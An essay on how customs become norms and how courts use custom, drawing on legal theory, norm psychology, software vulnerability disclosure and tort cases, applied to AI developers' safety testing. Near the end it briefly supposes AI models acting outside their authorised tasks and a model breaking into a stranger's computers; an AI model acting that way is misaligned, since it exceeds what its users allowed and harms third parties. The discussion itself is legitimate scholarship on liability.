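Mattei-Gentili traces the puzzle to a confusion between what a custom is and how a court establishes that one exists. He adopts Bicchieri's theory and says a custom consists of a practice and shared normative expectations. A custom is *law* because a legal system recognises it, so the participants need not believe that the law requires anything. He therefore criticises the International Law Commission for asking whether states act from a sense of legal obligation.

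On his account, a company that publishes must believe that others think developers ought to publish, and that they expect it to share this view. This belief can be true before there is a custom. Suppose that three companies have published and that researchers now complain about those that haven't. If a fourth company publishes because of the complaints, it is right about what the researchers think. The researchers may think developers ought to publish simply because they believe it makes models safer.

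This removes the circularity, but it doesn't explain why researchers begin to complain about one omission and not another. Mattei-Gentili admits that no single feature explains why some patterns give rise to normative expectations.

He divides the proof of a custom into two inferences. A court first generalises from repeated acts to a practice, then asks what best explains how people react to departures from it. If companies criticise a rival that withholds its results, and the rival hides the omission or calls it a delay, a shared expectation may explain this better than self-interest or caution. The same documents can support both inferences, as long as the court gives separate reasons for each. He proposes that, to recognise a custom, a court should find it more probable than not and be able to give a coherent account of both the conforming acts and the departures.

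The distinction lets him answer Kirgis and Roberts. Even if the judges in *Nicaragua* said little about practice, that does not show that some customs need little practice, because the judges may have reached the wrong result or explained a correct one badly. He is right that a judgment is poor evidence of what custom consists of. But his method depends on which rival explanations the court considers, since a company may denounce a competitor's silence only to win that competitor's customers.

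Cho, in *Why Do Nations Obey Custom?*, thinks the circle arises because lawyers separate practice from belief. Cho compares them to the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's visitor to Oxford, who sees the colleges and libraries and then asks where the university is. For Cho, *opinio juris* is the way the conduct is organized, not something separate from it.

One of Cho's examples is the *Paquete Habana*, a 1900 case about two fishing boats that the US Navy had captured off Cuba. Navies had long spared such boats, and the majority of the US Supreme Court saw a rule in that history, while the dissent saw only acts of grace. For Cho, following a rule and showing grace would be two different practices, even if every boat went free in both.

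That is a good reason not to let more practice make up for less belief, or the reverse, as Kirgis does, and it resembles Postema's complaint about additive theories. It explains less well how a custom begins. Cho describes a life cycle in which states first learn from one another's conduct, then come to see the pattern as a rule, and finally absorb it as their own standard. In the first stage, then, the conduct exists before the rule does. Yet Cho also writes that the pattern "emerges from a shared belief in its legal reality", which is very close to the premise that caused the problem.

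### The second company and the tenth

The solutions differ in what they require of the companies that follow the first. Ten is an arbitrary number that stands for a time when publication has become widespread.

| Solution | What the second company does or says | What has to hold by the tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Mistake | Publishes because it wrongly thinks it has to | So many companies share the belief that it has become true |
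| Desirable rule (Finnis, Lepard) | Publishes and judges that a common rule of this kind would be good | Most companies agree; for Finnis, enough also publish or acquiesce for people to treat the rule as authoritative |
| Articulation (D'Amato) | Publishes under the rule that the first company stated, without contesting it | Companies generally act on the stated rule, and protests have not stopped it from spreading |
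| Words that create obligations (Levine) | Says that developers owe the public their results, and defends the claim | Companies accept the rule as a reason for publishing and as a ground for criticising those that don't |
| Expectations (Mattei-Gentili) | Publishes for any reason, including advertising | Companies publish partly because they believe others do and think they should |
| No separation (Cho) | Takes the first company's conduct as a model | Companies treat publication as part of what a developer does, and can point to it as a rule |

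If the second company publishes but says it may stop at any time, it has contested D'Amato's rule and declined to use Levine's words. On Mattei-Gentili's account, there could still be a custom later, provided expectations changed.

The puzzle poses little problem for Hart's version of the practice-based account. He required people to treat a pattern as a standard, which they can begin to do without believing that it already was one. D'Amato and Mattei-Gentili also leave the account intact, because an observer can record claims, protests and expectations without deciding whether developers ought to publish. The same observer could record Lepard's beliefs about what is desirable, and even mistaken beliefs, without endorsing them. Finnis goes beyond practice when he explains why people should treat the converging pattern as authoritative, and Levine does so when he asks whether an appeal to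 a rule is warranted. The account would fail if the norm existed before anyone followed it, but then custom would not have created the norm.

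## Whether common practice comes to feel required

Mattei-Gentili left open why people come to treat some patterns as standards and not others. Psychologists have tested one possible explanation, that learning that most people do something makes a person think it ought to be done. Whether it does depends heavily on whether "ought" refers to the person's own view or to her guess about everyone else's.

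### What people infer from a percentage

Eriksson, Strimling and Coultas (2015) found that participants strongly associated "common" with "moral" in an implicit association test, which times how fast people sort words into paired categories. In further experiments, participants tended to infer that people ought to do what is common, and that people commonly do what they ought to. They also confused the two ideas when recalling what they had read. This complicates gathering evidence of a custom, because a witness who testifies that every firm in her trade runs a certain check may be remembering only that every firm is supposed to.

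The tendency to judge behaviour as more moral when it is common is usually called the "common is moral" heuristic, or mental short cut. The name comes from *The Role of a "Common Is Moral" Heuristic* (Lindström, Jangard and colleagues, 2018). In nine experiments, people judged both generous and selfish behaviour as more moral when it was common than when it was rare. In a 2017 press release from Karolinska Institutet, Björn Lindström suggested that this could explain why moral attitudes change over time, including attitudes to public goods.

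In *People Update Their Injunctive Norm and Moral Beliefs*, Deutchman, Kraft-Todd and colleagues (2024) asked separately about people's own views and their beliefs about others. They ran a pilot and five main studies with 2,671 people recruited online. The scenarios included talking in a library, cheating on a test, stealing a colleague's lunch and wearing socks with sandals. In the main studies, participants rated each behaviour, answered trivia questions as a distraction, and rated it again after learning that 20 or 80 per cent of the people in the scenario were doing it. The table gives the pooled changes in standard deviations, a measure of how widely ratings vary.

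| Statement rated | Change on learning that 80 per cent do it | Change on learning that 20 per cent do it |
|---|---|---|
| Most people would approve | +0.81 | −0.16 |
| Other people think it is moral | +0.47 | −0.11 (not statistically significant) |
| I think it is moral | +0.007 (not statistically significant) | −0.08 |
| I would do it | +0.08 | −0.12 |

People who learned that a behaviour was common changed their estimate of public opinion a lot and their own opinion hardly at all. Deutchman and colleagues write in their summary that moral judgments rose too, but in the pooled figures only beliefs about other people's morality rose. Their results are still compatible with Lindström's. In each study, people who heard "80 per cent" shifted their own moral ratings upwards relative to people who heard "20 per cent", by between 1 and 6 points on a 100-point scale. The pooled figures suggest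 that much of this gap arose because people lowered their ratings of rare behaviour. Researchers can't distinguish this from a liking for common behaviour if they only compare common behaviour with rare behaviour.

The large effect may reflect a reasonable inference rather than a bias. If sixteen of the twenty people in a library are talking, a newcomer can sensibly conclude that people there don't mind. Approval is also weaker than obligation, but the gap between the two groups was about as large, at 28 to 30 points, when the researchers instead asked to what extent other people think "you should" engage in the behavior.

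These results fit Bicchieri's theory, because learning what others do appears to create both of the expectations she requires without changing anyone's own beliefs about what is right. It provides less of what Hart required, because a person who thinks that others approve of a rule may not use it to criticise anyone or accept criticism under it herself.

Learning how common a behaviour was changed perceived approval most for conventions, less for fairness and least for harm. For harmful acts such as stealing the lunch, participants' own moral ratings fell slightly even when they learned that most people did it. If firms resemble these participants, they will treat a rival's reporting format as a standard more readily than they accept a rival's dangerous shortcut.

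The studies relied on American-style online samples, a few scenarios and what people said they would do. Participants answered the same questions twice, so some may have guessed what the researchers wanted. The pooled analysis was not planned in advance, and it covers only disapproved behaviour, because ratings of the good behaviour were already near the top of the scale.

Large surveys show the same association outside the laboratory but can't establish its cause. *The common-is-moral association is stronger among less religious people* uses answers from more than 35,000 people in 31 European countries, who rated how frequent and how justified they considered eight questionable acts, including cheating on taxes. The two ratings tended to rise together. *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* compares 150 pairings of a behaviour with a situation and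 reports a correlation of 0.84 between perceived commonness and appropriateness. The researchers point out that norms may shape behaviour as well as be shaped by it.

Imitation can't fully explain how norms form. *Appropriateness ratings of everyday behaviors in the United States* points out that if everyone learned what is appropriate from other people, a behaviour's effects could never influence anyone's judgment of it, so somebody has to judge the behaviour directly. Strimling, Eriksson and colleagues (2025), in *Global directions of change in moral norms*, use 33 moral issues and survey data from 94 societies to test a theory that moral norms change mainly through arguments about harm, fairness and liberty. One motive for the theory, they write, was an earlier finding that opinion on 27 issues changed in almost the same pattern in the United States and Britain over half a century. If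 people only copied what was common around them, opinion in the two countries could easily have changed in different ways. Strimling and colleagues also give the example of unmarried couples living together, once a scandal in Sweden and now the normal prelude to marriage. This change could be explained by imitation or by argument, because the practice spread while people were arguing about it.

### Hibbles and Glerks

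Because adults come to an experiment with opinions about libraries and cheating, Roberts, Gelman and Ho (2016), in *So it is, so it shall be*, invented two groups, the Hibbles and the Glerks, and gave them different but morally neutral habits, such as which toys they played with. Children aged 4 to 13 and adults then judged a Hibble who behaved like a Glerk. According to the University of Michigan's *Kids think stereotypes reflect how world should be*, the children thought this was bad, though less strongly as they got older. Adults did not make the same judgments. *Children's descriptive-to-prescriptive tendency replicates (and varies) cross-culturally* repeated the procedure in mainland China and found the tendency there too.

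The children knew of no reason for the habits and no penalty for breaking them, so this is the clearest evidence that a mere regularity can seem obligatory. But the effect may have little to do with social rules. *Categories convey prescriptive information across domains and development* reports studies with 747 children and adults, in which children also said it was wrong for an invented animal to behave unlike the rest of its kind. People don't think of animals as having customs, so the children may have been treating an unusual member of a category as defective.

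Tworek and Cimpian (2016) proposed an explanation that extends to adults. People tend to explain a regularity by something inherent in it and pay less attention to outside causes such as history or advertising. For example, they suppose that we give roses on Valentine's Day because roses are beautiful. Explaining a regularity this way makes it seem good as well as usual. Five studies with 629 children and adults supported the idea. If it is right, common practice feels required partly because people suppose that it has a justification, even when they haven't looked for one. This would partly support justification-based theories, but only as accounts of psychology, since the supposed justification may be false.

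### When others preach one thing and do another

Practice and approval usually coincide, so Bicchieri and Xiao (2009), in *Do the right thing*, made them conflict. They used a dictator game, in which one player divides a sum of money and the other has to accept the division. They led the dictators to expect either selfishness or fairness in what other dictators did, and also in what other dictators thought one should do.

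Bicchieri and Xiao found that when beliefs about what others did conflicted with beliefs about what others approved of, the first predicted choices in a dictator game and the second had no significant effect. So a group that keeps praising a rule after most members have stopped following it will probably not hold the rest to it for long. But approval had less chance to matter in this experiment than in many real settings, because the recipient in a dictator game can't respond. A company that breaks a norm, for example, usually hears from its critics.

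### How many people it takes to change a convention

A practice that has come to feel required may still give way to another. Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, measured how large a determined minority must be to cause such a change. They put 194 people into ten online groups of 20 to 30. In each round, the members met in random pairs, saw a picture of a face and each typed a name for it. A pair earned money if the names matched and lost money if they didn't. Every group soon settled on one name. The researchers then added confederates who always used a different name.

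In the five groups where confederates made up less than a quarter of the population, an average of only 6 per cent of the other members were using the new name at the end. In the five groups where they made up a quarter or more, most of the others switched. The largest minority that failed was 21 per cent and the smallest that succeeded was 25 per cent. In one pair of groups, a single extra confederate made the difference between failure and success.

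The researchers' model explains this sharp threshold by assuming that people choose whichever name would have earned them the most in their recent meetings. The researchers estimated that participants remembered about 9 to 13 meetings. For example, someone who remembers 12 would switch once at least 7 of those partners had used the new name. While only the confederates use it, the chance of this is about 0.07 per cent if they make up 15 per cent of the group, and about 1.4 per cent, or 20 times as high, if they make up 25 per cent. Each person who switches makes others more likely to switch, and above the threshold people adopt the new name faster than they abandon it.

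Centola and colleagues don't regard 25 per cent as a universal figure. Earlier theorists and observers had proposed anything from 10 to 40 per cent, and in their own model the threshold rises with the length of people's memories. *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments* reports a later and larger laboratory test in which people's preferences shifted gradually, so that they had to weigh the benefit of abandoning the norm against the disadvantage of standing out. In the naming game, nobody cared which name the group adopted. The group changed a convention in Lewis's sense, and the experiment contains no evidence that anyone thought using the old name was wrong.

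### The Haifa day-care centres

A penalty may not strengthen the feeling that a practice is required, even where that feeling already exists. The best-known evidence is *A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000), which studied ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, in 1998. The centres closed at four, and a teacher had to wait with any child whose parents were late. After four weeks of counting late pickups, six centres chosen at random began to fine parents 10 shekels (about $2.70) per child for a delay of ten minutes or more. They dropped the fine after twelve weeks.

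The six centres each averaged 8 late arrivals a week before the fine, about 16 during it, and about 19 in the four weeks after it ended. The four centres without a fine averaged 10, 9 and 8 over the same three periods.

"A Fine Is a Price", the title of Gneezy and Rustichini's paper, suggests that parents may have felt that lateness imposed on the teacher until the fine turned it into a service they could buy. On this reading, the fine weakened a norm, and cancelling the fine didn't bring the norm back. But Gneezy and Rustichini first give a different explanation. The contract did not specify what would happen if parents were late, so they might have feared that the centre would eventually expel their child. They learned from the fine that nothing worse than 10 shekels was likely. In that case, parents stopped fearing expulsion, and perhaps no norm was involved. We can't tell from counts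 of late arrivals which explanation is right, because nobody recorded whether parents thought lateness was wrong.

Econlib reports that the economist Ariel Rubinstein cited the study as an example when he complained that behavioural economists accept "sexy" results without enough criticism. He objected mostly to the method, according to Truth on the Market's *Rubinstein on Behavioral Economics* (2007). Gneezy and Rustichini then repeated the experiment in ten centres over 18 weeks for *The Second Day-Care Center Study* (2005), and arranged for Rubinstein to telephone the managers and check. Lateness again rose when the fine began and did not fall when it ended. This time the researchers also tracked individual families, and those who had been late most often before the fine increased their lateness most.

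The second study is better evidence that the first result was real than that it applies widely. The same two economists ran both studies, in the same kind of centre and with the same small fine. In a later online survey experiment, people who imagined themselves as parents in such a centre said that a fine would make them late less often. They returned to their original answers once the fine was removed, and showed very little sign that the fine had displaced their sense of obligation. People may misjudge what they would do at the end of a working day, so the survey doesn't refute the field studies. Gneezy and Rustichini themselves accept that a very large fine would have kept everyone punctual.

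### Five firms and their lawyers

In these experiments, the researchers chose at random who would hear that a practice was common or who would face a fine. This random assignment, which industry records lack, is how we know that hearing a practice is common changes what people think others approve of. The result is harder to apply to an industry with five large firms.

With five firms, one defector is 20 per cent and two are 40 per cent, so we learn almost nothing from a threshold of 25 per cent. Centola's participants met at random and did not know the size of their group, whereas firms know exactly who their rivals are and can negotiate, sign a joint code or lobby for a statute. A firm can also see its largest rival drop a practice the day it happens, and that may influence the firm more than what all the smaller firms do.

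A firm's words are harder to interpret than a participant's answers because the firm has legal and commercial reasons for choosing them. If it calls its safety check an industry duty, anyone who later sues it for skipping the check can use that statement against it. Its lawyers will therefore prefer "voluntary", even if its engineers would be ashamed to omit the check. A firm might also call a practice a duty because a rival can't afford it. The laboratory findings probably apply best to individual engineers, researchers and managers, who form expectations about their profession as other people do and keep them when they change jobs.

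### Software flaws, from mailing list to statute

The disclosure of software vulnerabilities, flaws that an attacker can use to break into a system, shows how firms behaved over a longer period. In the early 1990s, someone who found a flaw could tell the vendor privately or report it to the CERT Coordination Center, which the US government had funded at Carnegie Mellon University after a worm spread across the internet in 1988. The centre generally withheld details until a fix was ready. Some vendors took many months to produce one, and others ignored the report. In 1993 dissatisfied researchers got their own mailing list, Bugtraq, where members published flaws in full, often with instructions for exploiting them.

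Full disclosure spread as more researchers adopted it, but they also defended it by arguing that vendors repaired the flaws that embarrassed them. Vendors replied that publishing flaws equipped criminals. At this stage the two groups held rival standards and criticised each other, and the industry had no shared norm.

Deadlines offered a possible compromise. In 2000 a researcher known as Rain Forest Puppy published a policy that gave vendors five working days to respond, and the CERT Coordination Center said it would normally publish vulnerabilities 45 days after they were reported, whether or not a fix existed. The argument continued, and in 2001 Scott Culp of Microsoft called full disclosure "information anarchy". The following year Steve Christey and Chris Wysopal submitted a draft process to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes technical standards for the internet, but withdrew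 it after members objected that the subject was outside the group's remit. The draft stated a rule clearly, as D'Amato would require, but there was not yet enough agreement to adopt it.

Large firms with research teams later gave deadlines more force. Google's Project Zero, which started in 2014, gave vendors 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing it. That deadline gives vendors a selfish reason to hurry, whether or not they feel obliged to, so prompt repairs are weak evidence of a norm. A dispute in January 2015 is better evidence. Google published a flaw in Windows two days before Microsoft's scheduled fix, and Microsoft protested that Google should have waited. Microsoft argued about what a considerate researcher does near the end of a deadline, and did not claim that it could keep flaws secret indefinitely. The next month, Google added a grace period of up to 14 days for vendors with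 a fix on the way.

Uptake and argument both helped establish the norm here, with some help from power, since few researchers could have imposed a timetable on Microsoft. Each publisher still set its own number of days. The more general agreement was that researchers should report privately first, vendors should respond and fix the problem, and secrecy should not last forever.

International standards then put much of this into writing. ISO/IEC 30111, on how vendors should handle reports, appeared in 2013, and ISO/IEC 29147, on disclosure, in 2014. Neither had legal force of its own, but they described competent handling, which made it easier for customers and researchers to criticise a vendor that had no address for reports. In 2020 the US cybersecurity agency ordered federal civilian agencies to publish disclosure policies. Agencies that had never had one adopted one because of the order.

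The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, partly codifies existing custom. It requires manufacturers of products with digital elements to have a policy on coordinated disclosure and to publish information about flaws they have fixed, as careful vendors were already doing. The Act also creates a new duty. A manufacturer that learns that attackers are actively exploiting a flaw in its product must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72. No custom among vendors and researchers had required this, and many people who practised the custom opposed it. In a 2023 open letter against the proposal, dozens of security specialists warned that governments would accumulate knowledge of unrepaired flaws. The legislators kept the 24-hour deadline but allowed authorities to delay passing on a report in some circumstances.

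Fines under the Act can reach €15 million or 2.5 per cent of worldwide turnover, so the 10-shekel fine in Haifa is a poor guide to whether firms will comply. It may be a better guide to whether they keep up habits that carry no fine under the Act, such as answering a researcher's letter courteously or warning a competitor that uses the same faulty code. The reporting duties began only on 11 September 2026, so it is too early to tell whether those habits will last or whether firms will let their lawyers decide that a timely report to the authorities is enough.

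## What courts do when they apply custom

When no statute covers a dispute, one side may rely on a custom instead. The judge can treat the common practice as the rule, treat it as evidence of what the rule requires, or enforce it only if it is reasonable. Courts have done all three, depending largely on whether the case concerns relations between states, a contract or an accident.

### How much practice international judges examine

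In the North Sea case, the International Court of Justice looked at about fifteen boundaries and explained why it discounted them. Few judgments go into that much detail. Stephen Choi and Mitu Gulati studied the decisions of international courts for a chapter in Bradley's *Custom's Future*, and found that judges fell far short of the inquiry that the official two-element test requires. The judges tended to rely on documents such as treaties and earlier judgments instead of surveying what states do.

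Stefan Talmon reached a similar conclusion about the International Court of Justice in *Determining Customary International Law* (2015). He distinguished induction, in which judges infer a rule from particular acts and statements, from deduction, in which they derive it from a principle they already accept. He found that the Court mainly used a third method, assertion, in which the judges simply state that a rule is customary.

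The Court sometimes uses induction. In 2012 it had to decide whether Italian courts could hear claims against Germany for massacres and forced labour during the Second World War. The judges reviewed statutes and court decisions from many countries and found that states generally kept their immunity from such claims.

In 2002, the Court used deduction to decide a case about a Belgian warrant for the arrest of the Congolese foreign minister. It held that a serving foreign minister is immune from arrest abroad, mainly because a minister who risks arrest whenever she travels can't do the job of representing her country. Christine Van den Wyngaert, the judge Belgium had appointed for the case, objected in her dissent that the majority had not shown any general practice of granting foreign ministers such immunity.

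Talmon observed that the International Court of Justice tends to deduce a rule when practice is missing, too new or too varied to support induction. He denied that this divides customary law into traditional and modern kinds, because the same judges use whichever method the material allows. This counts against any theory that says the Court consistently applies one account of custom.

Judges have little reason to prove a customary rule that both sides accept, so asserting it without proof is easier to defend. In the 1990s, Hungary argued that necessity excused it from completing a system of dams on the Danube. The Court took the conditions for that excuse from a draft by the International Law Commission and said that they reflected custom, without surveying state practice itself. Hungary and Slovakia had already agreed that those conditions applied.

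These studies also measure only what judges write, and judges may read more evidence than they cite. The parties often file hundreds of pages on state practice, and a judge who cites a treaty may be using it as a summary of that evidence. Still, when a court asserts a rule without citing the practice behind it, the losing state can't see which acts persuaded the judges, or point out that some were done out of courtesy rather than legal obligation. The two-element test requires state practice in principle, but in many judgments the court relies on someone else's survey of that practice, or nobody has surveyed it.

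### Usages of trade

In American commercial law, a party who relies on a custom must prove its existence and scope as facts. Section 1-303(c) of the Uniform Commercial Code contains the test of justified expectation that Postema cited. A practice or method of dealing is a usage if people in a place, vocation or trade observe it regularly enough to justify an expectation that it will be observed in the transaction at issue. If a trade association has written the usage into a code, the judge interprets that text as a question of law.

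A trade usage can explain, supplement or qualify the terms of a contract. It binds a party who belongs to the trade or ought to know of the usage, even if they were not thinking of it when they signed. But the contract's express terms prevail if the two cannot reasonably be reconciled.

*Nanakuli Paving v. Shell Oil* (1981) shows that a trade usage can create an exception to a contract's price term. Nanakuli, a paving company in Hawaii, bought asphalt at Shell's posted price at the time of delivery. Shell raised that price from $44 to $76 a ton in January 1974. Nanakuli argued that suppliers to the paving trade on Oahu customarily charged the old price for work a paver had already bid on, and that Shell had done so twice before. The jury agreed. The trial judge set the verdict aside, but a federal appeals court restored it because the jurors could reasonably have read the usage as an exception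 to the posted price.

This appears to follow the practice-based account, since the merchants' conduct supplies the rule and nobody asks whether price protection is wise. But the Code's official comment recognises usages that "the great majority of decent dealers" observe, even if others who cut corners disagree. It also lets courts intervene if "an unconscionable or dishonest practice" becomes standard, and practice is normally enough only because judges keep this power.

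The legal scholar Lisa Bernstein doubted that merchants share as many usages as the Uniform Commercial Code assumes. In *The Questionable Empirical Basis of Article 2's Incorporation Strategy* (1999), she examined how American trade associations in hay, grain and feed, textiles, and silk tried to write down their customs in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. The merchants often disagreed about what common terms meant and what ordinary practice was, so writing the rules meant choosing between practices or replacing them. Bernstein concluded that usages of trade in the Code's sense may not consistently exist even in fairly close-knit groups of merchants.

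Association debates probably exaggerate the disagreement, because members rarely debate terms that everyone understands. Bernstein's evidence is also weaker against local usages, which the Code recognises, than against national ones. On Oahu only a couple of firms supplied asphalt, and a jury could learn how each had behaved. But in a later study of published cases, *Custom in the Courts* (2015), she found that the usual proof of a usage was testimony from the parties or their employees, with few statistics or neutral experts. A jury relying on such testimony may end up deciding what the trade ought to do instead of what it does.

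Courts may also mistake years of leniency for a duty to be lenient, a problem Bernstein identified in her work on arbitration in the grain trade. Merchants who want to keep dealing with each other often forgive a late delivery or a small shortage, but they expect an arbitrator to apply the written contract if the relationship breaks down. Similarly, Larry Brennan didn't press Frank Ellis for his lost hay, but he would not have expected to lose the right to do so.

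A business that pays for access to an AI model could argue that pre-deployment testing is a usage of trade, and that the developer broke the contract by releasing an update without it. The business would have to identify a particular test that developers run regularly enough for customers to count on. General evidence that developers "test their models" would do little to prove this. The Code's rules on sales mainly concern goods, so a court might not apply them to an online service, though American courts use a similar standard for other contracts. The developer can avoid the argument in future by stating in its terms that it promises no particular test.

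### The tugs without radios

People who suffer an accident often have no contract with the company that caused it and no say in its customs. In negligence cases, courts decide whether the company took reasonable care. The leading American decision on what custom proves about reasonable care is *The T.J. Hooper*, which Judge Learned Hand wrote for a federal appeals court in New York in 1932.

In March 1928 two tugs, the *Montrose* and the *T.J. Hooper*, were towing barges of coal from Norfolk, Virginia, to New York. The weather looked fair, but the government's station at Arlington, which broadcast forecasts twice a day, predicted increasing winds. The master of another northbound tug heard the gist of the forecast, saw his barometer falling and took shelter behind the Delaware Breakwater. Three more tugs followed him in. The *Montrose* and the *Hooper* had no working radio receivers and carried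 on. An easterly gale caught them off New Jersey, and each lost a barge with its cargo.

The cargo owners sued the barge company, which sued the tug company. The trial judge found both the tugs and the barges unseaworthy, the tugs because they lacked reliable receivers. He held the two companies jointly liable for the lost coal and made the tug company pay half the loss of the barges.

On appeal, the tug company argued that its industry had not generally adopted receivers. Hand agreed that only one line supplied sets to its tugs and the others left it to the crews, but he did not accept this as a defense. A receiver was cheap, reasonably reliable if maintained, and a great protection to the barges. Reasonable prudence is usually common prudence, he wrote, but a whole industry "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices". Courts must decide in the end what care requires,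 and some precautions are so imperative that a company is not excused for omitting them even if everyone else does too.

The appeals court upheld the decision against the tugs. A federal statute required radios on some ships, but Hand did not rely on it because it concerned transmitters for calling for help, and these tugs needed to receive news.

Hand's remark about universal disregard went further than the case required. By his own account there was no custom either way, since some tugs had receivers and others didn't. He could hold the tug company liable simply by saying that those who thought receivers necessary were right and the rest "too slack". The trial judge, on the same evidence, found that coastwise tugs almost universally carried receivers, because so many masters brought their own. On that view the tug company lost because it departed from a custom, and the case is a poor test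 of whether a court may condemn one.

The two judges disagreed about whose practice counted. A similar question would arise if engineers at most AI developers ran an informal pre-release check that no company required. A court could treat the check as a practice of the profession that one developer had failed to support, or as evidence that the companies had no practice.

Hand later gave a formula for the judgment that he thought courts had to make. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose, he wrote that an owner is negligent if

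*B* < *PL*

where *B* is the burden of a precaution, *P* is the probability of an accident without it and *L* is the loss the accident would cause. With a precaution that only reduces the risk, the comparison is with the reduction. To take invented figures, a test that costs $2 million and cuts the chance of a $500 million loss from 3 to 2 per cent saves $5 million on average. A developer that omitted it would be negligent even if no rival ran it. The same test would not be worth requiring if the loss at stake were $100 million, even if every rival ran it for publicity. The formula makes no mention of custom. Custom still helps a court estimate the figures, because a test that four competitors run every month is plainly affordable.

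### Custom as evidence of reasonable care

American courts did not always take Hand's view. In 1890 Pennsylvania's highest court heard a case about a railway worker killed on a car whose broad-gauge body sat on narrow-gauge wheels. It held that the ordinary usage of the business was the "unbending test" of negligence in methods and machinery. Since railways commonly carried cars that way, the employer was not liable. Oliver Wendell Holmes, writing for the US Supreme Court in 1903, rejected this approach. "What usually is done may be evidence of what ought to be done", he wrote, but reasonable prudence determines what ought to be done, whether or not people usually do it.

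Holmes's view is the general rule in the United States today. The American Law Institute, a body of judges and scholars that publishes influential summaries of American law, states it in section 13 of its *Restatement (Third) of Torts*. Following custom is evidence of reasonable care, and departing from it in a way that increases the risk is evidence of negligence, but the jury may still decide otherwise in either case.

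*Trimarco v. Klein* (1982) shows why evidence of custom is persuasive. A tenant fell through a bathtub enclosure made of ordinary glass. His witnesses testified that landlords had commonly used shatterproof glass since at least the 1950s. New York's highest court held that a jury could rely on this testimony, because a custom reflects the judgment and experience of many people and shows that a precaution is feasible. But the jury also had to find the custom reasonable. The court ordered a new trial only because the first jury had heard about statutes that did not protect this tenant.

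Negligence law therefore combines practice and justification but gives justification priority. Roberts and Tasioulas also combine the two, but they use principle to decide what the custom is. An American jury can instead find that an industry has a clear custom and that the custom is careless, which Hart could easily accept.

Courts traditionally deferred more to doctors. A patient who sued for malpractice had to show, usually through an expert witness, that the doctor had departed from the profession's custom. Courts doubted that jurors could evaluate a treatment, and they trusted doctors to put patients first.

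Washington's Supreme Court broke with this rule in *Helling v. Carey* (1974). Barbara Helling lost much of her sight to glaucoma, which her eye doctors did not test for until she was 32. Experts on both sides agreed that the profession did not routinely test people under 40, because only about one in 25,000 of them has the disease. The court cited *The T.J. Hooper* and held the doctors negligent anyway, because the pressure test was cheap, harmless and reliable. Critics replied that the court had ignored the cost of testing everyone and following up false alarms, the kind of mistake that deference to professional custom is meant to prevent.

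Few courts went as far as that one, but many have moved away from strict deference to custom. In *The Quiet Demise of Deference to Custom*, Philip Peters (2000) counted twelve states that had expressly refused to treat medical custom as conclusive and nine more that described the standard of care as what a reasonable doctor would do. In 2024 the American Law Institute approved a restatement of malpractice law that also relies less on custom.

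Economists of law have given a better reason than expertise for deferring to some customs. William Landes and Richard Posner argued that when the people at risk are an industry's own customers, they can pay for more safety or go elsewhere, so the customary level of care is likely to suit both sides. An industry has no such reason to consider strangers. Richard Epstein used a similar argument against *The T.J. Hooper*, since the barge company had hired the tugs and could have insisted on radios. For an AI developer, the argument gives some support to deferring to custom when a business customer sues over a faulty product, but none when a model breaks into the computers of a company that never dealt with the developer.

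### What a court could expect of an AI developer

Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung applied this body of law to frontier developers in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (2024). They argued that existing law already requires developers to take reasonable care, but that nobody can be sure what courts will require of them until more cases arise or legislators specify it. The uncertainty is partly about custom, because there are few frontier developers, they change their methods with each generation of models, and their tests often have the same name but little else in common.

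Aidan Kierans and colleagues argued in 2025 that voluntary standards already carry legal force. A lawyer can use an industry standard as evidence of reasonable care, a customer can write it into a contract, and a regulator can accuse a company of deception for falsely claiming to follow one. A legislature can also reward compliance. Since 2018, Ohio has given companies a defence to some lawsuits over data breaches if their security programme conforms to a recognised framework.

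Kierans and colleagues are right that a voluntary standard can have legal consequences. But a standard that counts as evidence doesn't bind a developer as a statute does. A developer can win without following the standard if it took equivalent precautions, and can lose despite full compliance if a jury decides that the standard omitted an obvious test.

A company's own promises can matter as much as the industry's standards. *Negligent undertaking* is a claim against someone who takes on a protective task and performs it carelessly, which increases the danger or leads others to rely on it. It is the closest negligence law comes to Føllesdal's principle of non-manipulation. Like that principle, it would count more strongly against a developer that advertised a safety check and then dropped it. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) includes this claim alongside negligence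 and product liability.

In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Ramakrishnan defends negligence as the main basis of liability for developers of foundation models, the general-purpose models on which most AI products are built. Many scholars prefer strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful. He thinks negligence suits these models better because it is flexible and gives more weight to benefits that go to people other than the developer.

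Ramakrishnan also proposes a "malfunction doctrine" that would make custom less important. An injured person usually has to show which precaution the developer should have taken, and the practice of other developers is an obvious source of evidence. Under the proposed doctrine, a case could go to the jury without further evidence of carelessness if a model had behaved much like a person committing a crime or an intentional wrong, or had clearly violated legitimate expectations of safe performance. Product liability law already has a similar doctrine.

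The proposal would help people who can't discover how a developer tested its model. But courts would still have to decide what people may legitimately expect, and past practice would probably influence that decision. If every developer's models occasionally acted outside their authorised tasks, a defendant could argue that nobody legitimately expected otherwise. An injured person would reply, as Hand did, that the whole industry was too lax.

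### When the use of custom backfires

A custom of weak precautions can protect careless companies even when courts treat it only as evidence. If five developers all run the same undemanding test, each can cite the other four as evidence that it behaved normally. A jury with little technical knowledge may find this convincing, and the injured person has to pay an expert to explain what a better test would have revealed. Under *The T.J. Hooper*, a jury can reject the custom, but it needs information about the alternatives to do so, and the experts who know most about them may work for the companies concerned.

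When one developer adopts a new test, it shows that the test is feasible, and a lawyer can use this against any rival that lacks the test. This is useful if it persuades rivals to catch up, but it also gives them a reason to discourage the first developer, or to agree on a weaker common standard before anyone tries the stronger one. The practice can also be held against the first developer, which will find it hard to explain why if it later stops using the test.

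Under Rule 407 of the US *Federal Rules of Evidence*, an injured person can't use a repair made after an accident to prove that the defendant was negligent, because owners might otherwise leave a broken step unrepaired. The rule doesn't cover a precaution that a company adopted before the accident and then abandoned.

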